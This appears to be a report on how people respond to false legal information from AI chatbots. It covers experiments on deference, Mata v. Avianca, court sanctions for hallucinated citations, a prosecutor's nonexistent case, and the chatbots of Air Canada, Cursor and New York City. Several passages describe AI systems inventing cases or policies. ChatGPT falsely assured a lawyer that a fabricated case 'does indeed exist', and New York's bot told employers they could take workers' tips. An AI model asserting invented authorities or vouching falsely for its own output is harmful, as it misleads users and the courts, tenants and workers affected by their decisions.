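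It may have been reasonable for participants to follow the robot. They had only glimpsed the images, their average confidence was about 55 percent, and they never learned whether a decision had been correct. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they couldn't tell that it was guessing. The experiment shows that a second opinion can easily sway someone who is unsure, but not that people would give up a firm belief as readily. Those who kept their first identification had been about 66 percent confident in it, compared with 49 percent for those who switched.

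In the laboratory, people who switched were no more confident afterwards than before. They followed the robot without becoming convinced it was right. A tenant could likewise pack her things while still half suspecting that section 903 is nonsense. Asking her whether she believed the answer would then miss its effect on her.

Holbrook and colleagues think participants followed the robot more because it seemed competent than because they deferred to it as an authority. Their evidence is that people who rated it as more intelligent switched more often. But they collected those ratings after the task, when people who had repeatedly switched to agree with the robot had a reason to think well of it. If they are right, the robot had what French and Raven called expert power. An answer that cites a law also draws on legitimate power, which this experiment did not test.

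The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with an animated, humanlike robot and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine, closer in appearance to most chatbots, that displayed its verdict in a text box.

### Evidence that people discount AI advice

A February 2026 study had more encouraging results. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either an AI or a group of humans, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants who believed the advice came from an AI followed it no more often than those who believed it came from people. Both groups were right about two-thirds of the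 time, much like people in an earlier study who had no guidance.

On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it would show a similar gap, because they can often recognise a face as real or fake without help. Someone who ignored the guidance and got 67 percent of the faces right, the baseline the paper uses, would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. The actual averages are each three or four higher. Wrong guidance therefore seems to have influenced people about as strongly as correct guidance did, and their accuracy held up because the two effects cancelled out.

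The lack of a difference between AI and human advice is more convincing, because only the label varied. It suggests that people don't give advice extra weight because it comes from an AI. Jones and colleagues did find that people trusted chatbots more than human advisers (83 percent compared with 65), but their human advisers were other participants who had to argue their case in a live chat. The chatbots may have argued better.

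Pearson and colleagues also found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart when the guidance came from an AI, but found no such link for human guidance. Sophie Nightingale, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that AI guidance has "a quite specific ability to engender biases". The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests, because only one of the study's two attitude scales showed the link, and a link that is significant in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

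Jones and colleagues summarise older research with conflicting findings: some studies describe "algorithm aversion", in which people trust computers less than they should, and others "algorithm appreciation", in which they trust them too much. Some people reject AI legal help outright, such as a respondent in the opinion study *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) who wrote, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute." Such statements don't reliably predict behaviour, since the students described earlier trusted human experts more but relied on AI more.

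Knowledge offers some protection. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones only when participants were already very confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, although the second experiment did not repeat this. Expertise and a stake in the answer do not guarantee protection, since lawyers have both and courts keep finding invented cases in their filings.

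### Lay people and AI legal advice

Few researchers have studied how lay people respond to AI advice about the law. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the UK 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. ChatGPT had written half of the advice each person saw, and lawyers had written the rest. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each piece of advice, on a scale from 1 to 9.

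In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know who had written the advice rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller gap in the same direction. Another 50 people in the first experiment saw each piece of advice labelled with its source, and their ratings showed no significant preference (7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers). The gap was narrower in this group because the lawyers' ratings were higher, while ChatGPT's were no lower. The statistical evidence that labelling changed the preference is weak, but these results do not suggest that telling people an AI wrote the advice would put them off.

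One problem contains something very close to an invented authority. The user says his father got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders. ChatGPT accepted the misnamed law and told the user it prohibits causing an unnecessary obstruction. In another, the council has refused someone permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT cited several planning provisions and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission and can be any colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas.

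Schneiders and colleagues compared human and AI writers, and did not test whether people could tell true law from false. The two kinds of advice also differed in style, so the higher ratings for ChatGPT may have had nothing to do with its citations. Ratings of confidence, like ratings of trust, also don't show what people would actually do. The study does show that lay people can feel at least as ready to act on a chatbot's legal advice as on a lawyer's. Many people may seek such advice. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 45 percent of people said they would be likely to ask a chatbot for legal advice, and 58 percent said so for tenancy law.

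Research on companies' and public bodies' own chatbots has the same gap. Blanchard and colleagues found that few studies directly examine how people respond to false answers from these chatbots. None of the studies they reviewed varied the type of content, for instance by comparing a false policy provision with a false product description, so nobody has shown whether people check a rule more or less carefully than an ordinary fact.

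### The missing experiment

A researcher could safely test the effect of an invented rule by putting a small sum of money at stake. Participants would complete a task that takes everyone about 15 minutes and earn a £5 bonus, which they would then have to claim. A chatbot would tell half of them, "Anyone who took longer than ten minutes must give up the bonus." The other half would read the same sentence with "Under rule 14 of the payment policy" in front of it.

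The payment policy is a real document that anyone can open with one click. Half of each group gets a version that contains rule 14 and half gets one that ends at rule 13, which makes four groups. The chatbot is right only if the policy contains rule 14, but its wording is the same either way, so only people who open the policy can tell. The main outcome is whether a person gives up the £5. The researcher also records who opened the policy and asks afterwards what people believed, then explains the experiment and pays everyone in full.

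Suppose each group has 200 people and the results are as follows.

| Gave up the bonus | No rule cited | Rule cited | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong (no such rule) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 15 points (6 to 24) |
| Chatbot right (rule exists) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 10 points (0 to 20) |

The top row gives the effect of the invented rule. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

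√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from 15 − 9.4 to 15 + 9.4, or about 6 to 24 points. An effect of zero lies well outside it. With only 50 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −4 to 34, and the researcher could not rule out that the citation had no effect.

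Of every 1,000 people who read the answer with the invented rule, 450 would give up the bonus, but 300 would have done so without the citation. The citation therefore accounts for 150, and an assessor who attributed all 450 to it would overstate its effect threefold. The false instruction itself might still have caused many of the other 300, but measuring that would require another group that got no instruction.

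Comparing the two rows shows how well checking protects people. Without a citation, 10 percentage points more people give up the bonus when the rule exists than when it doesn't. With a citation, the gap is 5 points. This could mean that people who see a rule number feel less need to open the policy, and the record of who opened it would help confirm this. A citation could also widen the gap, because a rule number tells people exactly where to look.

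Two hundred people per group are too few to tell whether the citation has a different effect when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong. The estimated effect is 5 points smaller when the chatbot is right, but the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 18 points smaller to 8 points larger. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people, or 3,200 in all.

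A weakness of this design is that citing "Rule 14" makes the answer more specific as well as more official, and people may find specific answers more convincing whatever their source. An extra group could read an answer that cites an equally specific source with no authority, such as "According to post 14 on the participants' forum". If people followed that answer as often as the one citing the rule, the effect would come from the detail rather than deference to a rule.

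Losing £5 is also different from losing a home. People might give up a small bonus because arguing isn't worth the trouble, but fight much harder over an eviction. The researcher could repeat the experiment with bonuses of £1, £5 and £50 to see whether the citation has less effect when people stand to lose more. That would still leave out the fear of bailiffs, which an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers recreate.

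## Weighing the harm in court: fake citations, sanctions and rulings

Court records show what happened when people with something real to lose relied on invented law. An ethics committee would not let a researcher set up that situation. Judges have fined lawyers over fake citations, and some clients have lost their cases. It is much harder to tell how often the fake citation caused the loss, because some of these cases were already weak.

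### *Mata v. Avianca*, step by step

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

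The judge reconstructed what happened next from the filings, the chat history and sworn testimony (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and more cases, and it made them up. He worded these later requests as if such cases existed.

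Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

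On April 25 the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In the fake *Varghese* decision, a claim over one man's death turns without explanation into another man's complaint that an airline overbooked his flight. The text also cites decisions that don't exist. The lawyers admitted they couldn't find one of these, *Zicherman*, but didn't explain why. Castel thought anyone who read just the opening passages of *Varghese* would have seen that it made no sense.

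Schwartz had also looked for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it, certainly before the April filing and possibly before the first one. The failed search correctly indicated that the case did not exist, but he trusted the chatbot instead. He recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he presented undated screenshots of the exchange as the chatbot's assurance that its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel's order of May 4, which threatened sanctions, and that by then he strongly suspected the case was fake. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Whenever he asked, the reply was worthless as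 a check because it came from the same model that had invented the case.

On June 22, 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion.

### Who bears the harm

Castel began his order with a list of harms. Other judges have since made the same points, including Judge Linda Kevins of New York in January 2026, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Four of the harms fall on people or institutions that an assessor can identify.

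| Who bears it | Harm on Castel's list | What happened in *Mata* |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Time and money spent exposing the fakes | Avianca's lawyers hunted for cases that did not exist. They never asked for their fees, so nobody put a figure on the cost. |
| Client | Loss of arguments based on real precedents | The court dismissed Mata's claim, but real precedents might not have saved it. |
| Court | Time taken from other work | Castel searched for the cases, issued several orders and held a hearing. |
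| Judges named in the fakes | Damage to their reputations | ChatGPT attributed incoherent opinions to real judges. |

Castel also listed harms that are harder to blame on any one person. A fake opinion can attribute fictional conduct to a real company. It can make people more cynical about lawyers and courts, and a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real. He gave no evidence that these harms had happened, and it would be difficult to collect any. He did give a small example of fakes spreading, in which the lawyers hired to defend Schwartz's firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

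The client's loss is the easiest of these harms to exaggerate, because readers may assume that the fake cases caused it. Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that the court also dismissed Mata's claim against the airline, Avianca. But Avianca made its argument about the time limit before ChatGPT was involved, and Schwartz went looking for cases to answer it. To show that the chatbot caused Mata to lose his claim, one would have to find a real argument that a competent lawyer would have made and that would probably have succeeded.

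### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin relies mainly on what courts found or implied about hallucinated material. He includes a case only if the court discussed AI in more than a passing reference, and he does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

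An invented case therefore gets into the database only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it, the decision is accessible, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds it. If each of these four things happened half the time, the database would hold one in sixteen of the invented citations that reached a court. Nobody knows the real fractions. They must vary a good deal between countries, since Vaquill, a legal software company, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 in the database in October 2026. Charlotin says his American coverage is strong because court information is easier to get there.

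The list also leaves out disputes that never reach a ruling. For example, a claimant might accept a low settlement because her opponent's letter cited a fake case.

Charlotin does not think hallucinations in court filings are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Others describe the count as the tip of an iceberg. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* did so in 2025, when the database held 129 cases, because it included only those with a court ruling or disciplinary action. Matthew Lee, the barrister who keeps the British tracker, similarly told the Guardian in November 2026 that many lower-court decisions are never published.

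These views conflict less than they seem to. If the database held only one case in sixteen, the true total would be about 37,000 over three and a half years. That is a large number, but American courts alone handle many millions of cases a year. Invented citations can therefore be rare, as Charlotin says, even if most of them go uncounted, as Lee says. Neither claim shows how much harm the typical case does.

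The trend is also debatable. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the 19 percent fall between the first and third quarters largely to better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall probably reflects a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, but it had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier quarters. Charlotin will presumably find more third-quarter cases, which will shrink the gap. The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that a late-2025 ChatGPT model invented citations more often than a 2024 version, although lawyers may since have moved to stronger models or to tools that search a database. More lawyers may be checking their citations before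 filing, and judges may no longer write about an error they have seen many times. If misdescribed cases are replacing invented ones, people will notice fewer of the errors, and the count will fall faster than the harm.

### Who files them

Most of the people who file hallucinated material in court represent themselves. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American entries in October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. She studied only the second group. The British figures are similar. Lee provisionally classifies 64 percent of his 100 entries as self-represented and 18 percent as lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

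Pfefferkorn found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56 percent of cases and from the defendant's in 31 percent. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Half of those involved some version of ChatGPT, and six involved products from Westlaw, so paying for a specialist legal tool did not always prevent the problem.

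Pfefferkorn counted the firms that courts caught but did not compare them with the number of small firms that practise in those courts, so the count does not show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. Small firms may also be more exposed for reasons that have little to do with care, such as having no colleague to check a brief and no subscription to a good database. Schwartz had a colleague who could have checked, but his firm lacked the subscriptions.

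The high share of self-represented people matters more for assessing harm. A lawyer who files an invented case harms a client, whereas self-represented people mostly harm their own cases and are less able to check their citations. They are also closest to the tenant's situation. Pfefferkorn calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by the free or cheap tools they depend on. She may well be right, but her figures show how many filed hallucinated material, not how many would otherwise have won.

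### From a warning to a dismissed claim

The cases that make the news are not typical. An older copy of Charlotin's database has 50 entries for decisions dated December 3 to 15, 2025, one of which concerns a judge. Charlotin recorded the following outcomes for the other 49.

| Recorded outcome | Lawyers | Self-represented people |
|---|---|---|
| Order to pay a fine or costs, sometimes with other sanctions | 5 | 5 |
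| Warning or admonishment only | 4 | 13 |
| Something else, such as a struck filing or a referral to the bar | 7 | 7 |
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 31 |

Courts were usually more lenient with people who had no lawyer. But the largest sum in the list, $64,235 in fines and costs, was imposed on a self-represented litigant in California. A costs order can cover much more than the time wasted on fake citations, so they may not account for the full amount. By contrast, a federal court in California gave a lawyer only a warning for five fabricated decisions.

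Court sanctions can be severe. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon struck the plaintiff's briefs, imposed a $15,500 sanction, ordered payment of the other side's costs and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiff cannot bring them again. The total, including the other side's fees, was about $110,000. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a federal appeals court found more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations, fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal.

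Warnings do not always stop lawyers from filing false citations. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dealt with a lawyer who had been warned about false citations and then filed more of them. Pfefferkorn had already found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one with four within 30 days. These few cases do not show that warnings generally fail, because the records would not show which lawyers heeded them.

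### Separating the lawyer's punishment from the client's loss

A sanction is a poor measure of harm because judges base it largely on how the lawyer behaved. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if Mata's lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases in March. By then Avianca had already spent time searching for the cases. An early confession would have saved the court a good deal of work, but it would have reduced the lawyers' blame far more than the harm from the original brief. An Illinois court took the same approach when it ordered $59,500 in sanctions in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. It considered the most serious misconduct to be what the attorneys did after they had had time to find and disclose their errors.

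The federal rule that Castel applied also limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others like him. The $5,000 was his estimate of what deterrence required, not of what Avianca, the court and the misnamed judges had lost. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees come closer to measuring harm because they start from hours worked, but they cover only one victim, who usually has to request them.

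Clients do not always lose when their lawyers submit fake citations. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers "still win, despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits". In one case AFP describes, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his client's motion.

In *Moore v. City of Del City*, by contrast, a federal appeals court upheld the judgment against a self-represented woman. It also held, as an alternative ground, that it would dismiss her appeal as a sanction for misusing AI. She would have lost even without her fake citations.

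*Couvrette* is different because the dismissal was itself one of the sanctions. The plaintiff lost the chance to have a court decide those claims, whatever their merits. Valuing that loss still requires an estimate of how likely the claims were to succeed. Leaving aside legal costs, a claim with a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million is worth about $100,000 to the person who loses it, while a hopeless claim is worth nothing.

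In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court never weighed the arguments it struck along with the fictitious citations, although the defendant had not written the brief. Those arguments may have been hopeless, or another lawyer may have been able to support them with real decisions. Castel described this harm as the loss of arguments based on authentic precedents. A record of sanctions against lawyers doesn't show how often it happens.

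### Judges who relied on false citations

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a brief can only try to persuade the judge with it, but if the judge relies on the case in a ruling, it becomes part of an order that people have to obey.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a woman asked the trial court to reopen the divorce judgment, and the court refused. Her ex-husband's lawyer had drafted the order of refusal for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts, and it relied on two cases that did not exist. When she appealed, the same lawyer defended the order with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, and cited one of the invented cases in asking that she pay his client's legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, fined the lawyer $2,500 and sent the case back for a new hearing.

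The woman got a fresh hearing because the first decision relied on fake citations. She did not have to prove that she would have won with real ones. She was harmed by the delay, the cost of the appeal and the time she spent under an order that no law supported. The appeal undid the order only because she could pursue it and somebody looked up the cases, which the trial judge had apparently not done.

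Two American federal judges withdrew or replaced flawed rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after lawyers pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotes that did not appear in them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original had named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

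Many of the sources existed, and most of these errors were misdescribed authorities or false facts. They still show that a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the contents. An order also does more damage than a brief with the same mistake. Wingate's order took effect immediately, and lawyers elsewhere could have cited Neals's opinion as law.

False quotations in a ruling or a brief do not prove that the writer used AI. In December 2025 a Scottish employment tribunal corrected its judgment in *Peggie v Fife Health Board* after readers noticed quotations that the cited decisions did not contain. Charlotin lists the case as one of alleged AI use. The tribunal denied that AI was used and blamed the errors on correspondence between the judge and a colleague.

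### A nonexistent case in a child's prosecution

*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) raises the question of how to assess an invented authority that may have made no difference. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy with a serious sexual offence allegedly committed when he was 11. He is now 14, and the courts have kept his name secret. He asked the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully but do not retake its decision.

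Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the dates. The boy's solicitors asked the CPS in February 2026 to review its decision to charge him. On April 21 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and recorded her reasons in writing. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. By July the boy's claim had reached the High Court. MacDonald (2026) dealt with his requests for anonymity and a faster hearing in *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)*. But the CPS did not disclose the prosecutor's written record until October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing.

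The boy's lawyers then found that the record referred three times to a decision called *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529. Both sides soon agreed that no such decision existed. In a witness statement on October 15, the prosecutor said the citation was a mistake and she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision on the criminal responsibility of children. The next day the boy's lawyers asked to add a new ground to his claim. They argued that the legal propositions in the record were not in *R v JTB* either, contradicted the CPS's own guidance and were wrong in law.

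If they were right about *R v JTB*, the prosecutor's correction replaced an invented authority with a real one, but misdescribed it. An assessor should therefore be wary of a correction that only supplies the name of a real authority.

The court gave judgment on October 29. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" and asked whether this mattered to the outcome of the boy's challenge. "Our firm answer is no," they wrote. They held that the new ground was unarguable and refused to let him add it. They allowed two of his other grounds to proceed to a full decision, then rejected both.

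The judges' reasoning was short. The boy's barrister had accepted that the question was whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, wherever the prosecutor had found it. She had also accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others earlier in the judgment. If the principles were sound, the fictitious case was only a faulty citation for them.

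The judgment does not mention AI, as EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) points out. The link to AI comes from the Guardian, which said it understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the false case. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet". The Guardian's account is plausible, and earlier in 2026 the CPS had admitted putting AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Still, an assessor should record *R v J* as a nonexistent case that reportedly came from AI, not as a court finding about AI.

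### What materiality measures

In law, an error is material if it could have changed the outcome. The test for an invented authority is whether the conclusion still stands without the citation.

Suppose a housing adviser writes, "Under section 903, the landlord must give two months' notice." Section 903 does not exist, but the real section 12 requires two months. The advice is still correct without the false citation, so the error is immaterial. Now suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that section 903 gives her a seven-day deadline. Nothing else supports that deadline, so the error is material. A grader who checked only whether section 903 existed would score both errors the same.

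There is a good case for the ruling in *LYC*. Judicial review exists to correct unlawful decisions, and citing the wrong source for a correct rule does not make a decision unlawful. If the court had cancelled the decision, another prosecutor could have applied the same principles and continued the case. The boy and his sister, the alleged victim, would have waited longer for a trial and gained nothing. English law also generally requires judges to refuse a remedy in judicial review when it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same. If the prosecutor deserves criticism or discipline, her employer can deal with that without disturbing the case.

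The ruling is less convincing on how the fictitious case affected the prosecutor's decision. The judges asked whether the principles were correct, not how she came to rely on them. Deciding whether to prosecute a child takes judgment as well as law, and a prosecutor who believes that the Court of Appeal recently endorsed her approach may feel more confident and look less hard at the arguments against it. Perhaps she would have reached the same decision anyway, but the court did not need to find out, and we can't tell from its published reasons.

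The ruling also does not account for the work that the citation caused. The boy's lawyers had to search for a case that did not exist, compare the record with a different case and draft a new ground, all within two weeks of the hearing. The prosecutor had to make a statement, the judges had to deal with the point and the CPS carried out an internal review. Castel lists these harms to the opponent and the court, which arise whether or not the error is material. The CPS's extradition appeal also caused such work. Rose reports the judge's remark that the false citations had no impact on the argument or the judgment because the errors came to light before the hearing, but somebody still had to find them.

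Damage to trust is harder to measure. Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, told the Guardian that such an error is different when the professional works for the state, "because the power of the state is immense". A family that learns a prosecutor relied on an invented case may doubt that she considered the rest of the file properly, even after judges have said that she got the law right.

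The largest omission concerns similar errors in other cases, which may have gone unnoticed. The Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation did not remove the fictitious case, and the boy's lawyers found it only because he had sued and obtained the record. A defendant who never challenged the decision would probably not have seen it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 prosecution records each rely on an invented case, and that the legal principle attached to it is correct in 90 and wrong in 10. A court reviewing any of the 90 could fairly say that the error did not matter. In the other 10, a child might face trial on a false view of the law, and most of those children might never learn of it. An error that is immaterial in one case can therefore come from a harmful practice.

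A court reviewing a single decision after both sides have argued about it can often tell which group the case belongs to, but someone assessing an AI output before anybody has acted on it usually can't. If the assessor knows only that the cited case is invented and that one in ten such citations supports a false principle, she should count a 10 percent chance of serious harm, plus the near-certain burden of checking. She can improve that estimate by looking up the principle itself. If somebody at the CPS had done this in April, the record could have cited real law, or the prosecutor could have discovered before the hearing that she had none to cite.

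## Weighing the harm elsewhere: public bodies, companies and customers

A judge wrote up the prosecutor's nonexistent case, but that rarely happens with mistakes by companies and public bodies. Outsiders learn about those mostly from persistent customers, journalists and the occasional official inquiry. To compare these cases, an assessor can ask what was false, who acted on it, how and when it was discovered, and who was harmed.

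It also matters whether the false content was a rule or a piece of evidence, because a nonexistent study or event can only support a decision, and somebody still has to make it.

### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the answer Moffatt got from the airline's chatbot, which said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later.

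Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a real bereavement policy by getting one of its terms wrong, though Fortune later described this as a refund policy that didn't exist. The error may not have been a hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and kept asking. On February 8, 2023, 89 days after the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. The tribunal ruled a year later.

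The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website.

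Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. This is lenient towards customers who trust what they are told, but sensible when the source is the organisation that makes the rule.

The tribunal worked out that the two flights would have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars at the bereavement fare. It put the price Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

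The award does not cover the 15 months that Moffatt spent on the matter, or the losses of anyone else who got the same answer. Suppose 50 other customers had also bought tickets because of that answer and had given up when the airline refused to pay. At $650.88 each, they would have lost about $32,500 in total, and no tribunal decision would record the loss.

Other companies may not lose as easily. A small-claims decision does not bind the courts, and Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it said protected it. A company that produced such terms could argue that they protect it.

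### Cursor's one-device policy

In April 2025 some users of the code editor Cursor were being logged out whenever they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from a bot called "Sam". According to eWeek, the bot wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had no such policy.

The exchange spread on the forums Reddit and Hacker News, where people believed the policy was real and some threatened to cancel. Michael Truell, a co-founder, soon replied on Reddit that the policy did not exist. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports a wave of cancellations. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* says only that the invented policy "reportedly" led to cancellations. It is unclear how many customers left, and some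 may have left over the logouts, which were real.

These customers believed the rule but left rather than comply, which would have meant working on one device or paying for another subscription. An assessor who looked only for compliance would therefore have found no harm. Customers can usually leave a company whose rules they dislike, but tenants cannot opt out of a law in the same way.

Anysphere also had a strong motive to correct the error because it was losing money. Air Canada's error cost the customer money, and the airline resisted the claim for over a year. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but an assessor should expect faster corrections when the organisation that made the error loses money from it.

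### New York's chatbot and the harm of a false permission

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

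An answer saying that no rule forbids the conduct need not cite anything, so the assessor may have no citation to check. The assessor then has to search for a law that does forbid it, which takes more knowledge than checking whether a cited section exists.

False permissions and false prohibitions also harm different people. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she may not stay beyond seven days, she gives up a right. But if it tells a restaurant owner that he may take a tenth of the tips, his waiters, who never saw the answer, lose money. With ten waiters who each earn $100 a day in tips, the owner would take $100 a day, or $500 in a five-day week.

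The owner has no reason to complain about this answer, and the waiters may not know that the law protects their tips. The owner may also be easier to persuade than Milgram's participants, who had to overcome their own reluctance to give the shocks. An owner who already wants the money needs only to believe that taking it is legal. People may therefore check a welcome permission less carefully than an unwelcome ban, though this is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

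The contrast has exceptions. The owner could have to pay fines and back pay. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false permission to claim late, and the customer lost money when the airline refused to honour it. A false prohibition can also hurt other people, for example if a chatbot wrongly tells an employer that he may not hire refugees. An assessor should therefore ask whose rights or money the false rule puts at risk, as well as whether it permits or forbids something.

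The city had been warned that a chatbot could give people false information. In a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department worked on the tool, mentioned Air Canada's error and said, "That can't happen to government." *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot on its official website after the journalists published their findings. The city added a notice telling people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, although the tool was meant to explain the rules to people running a business.

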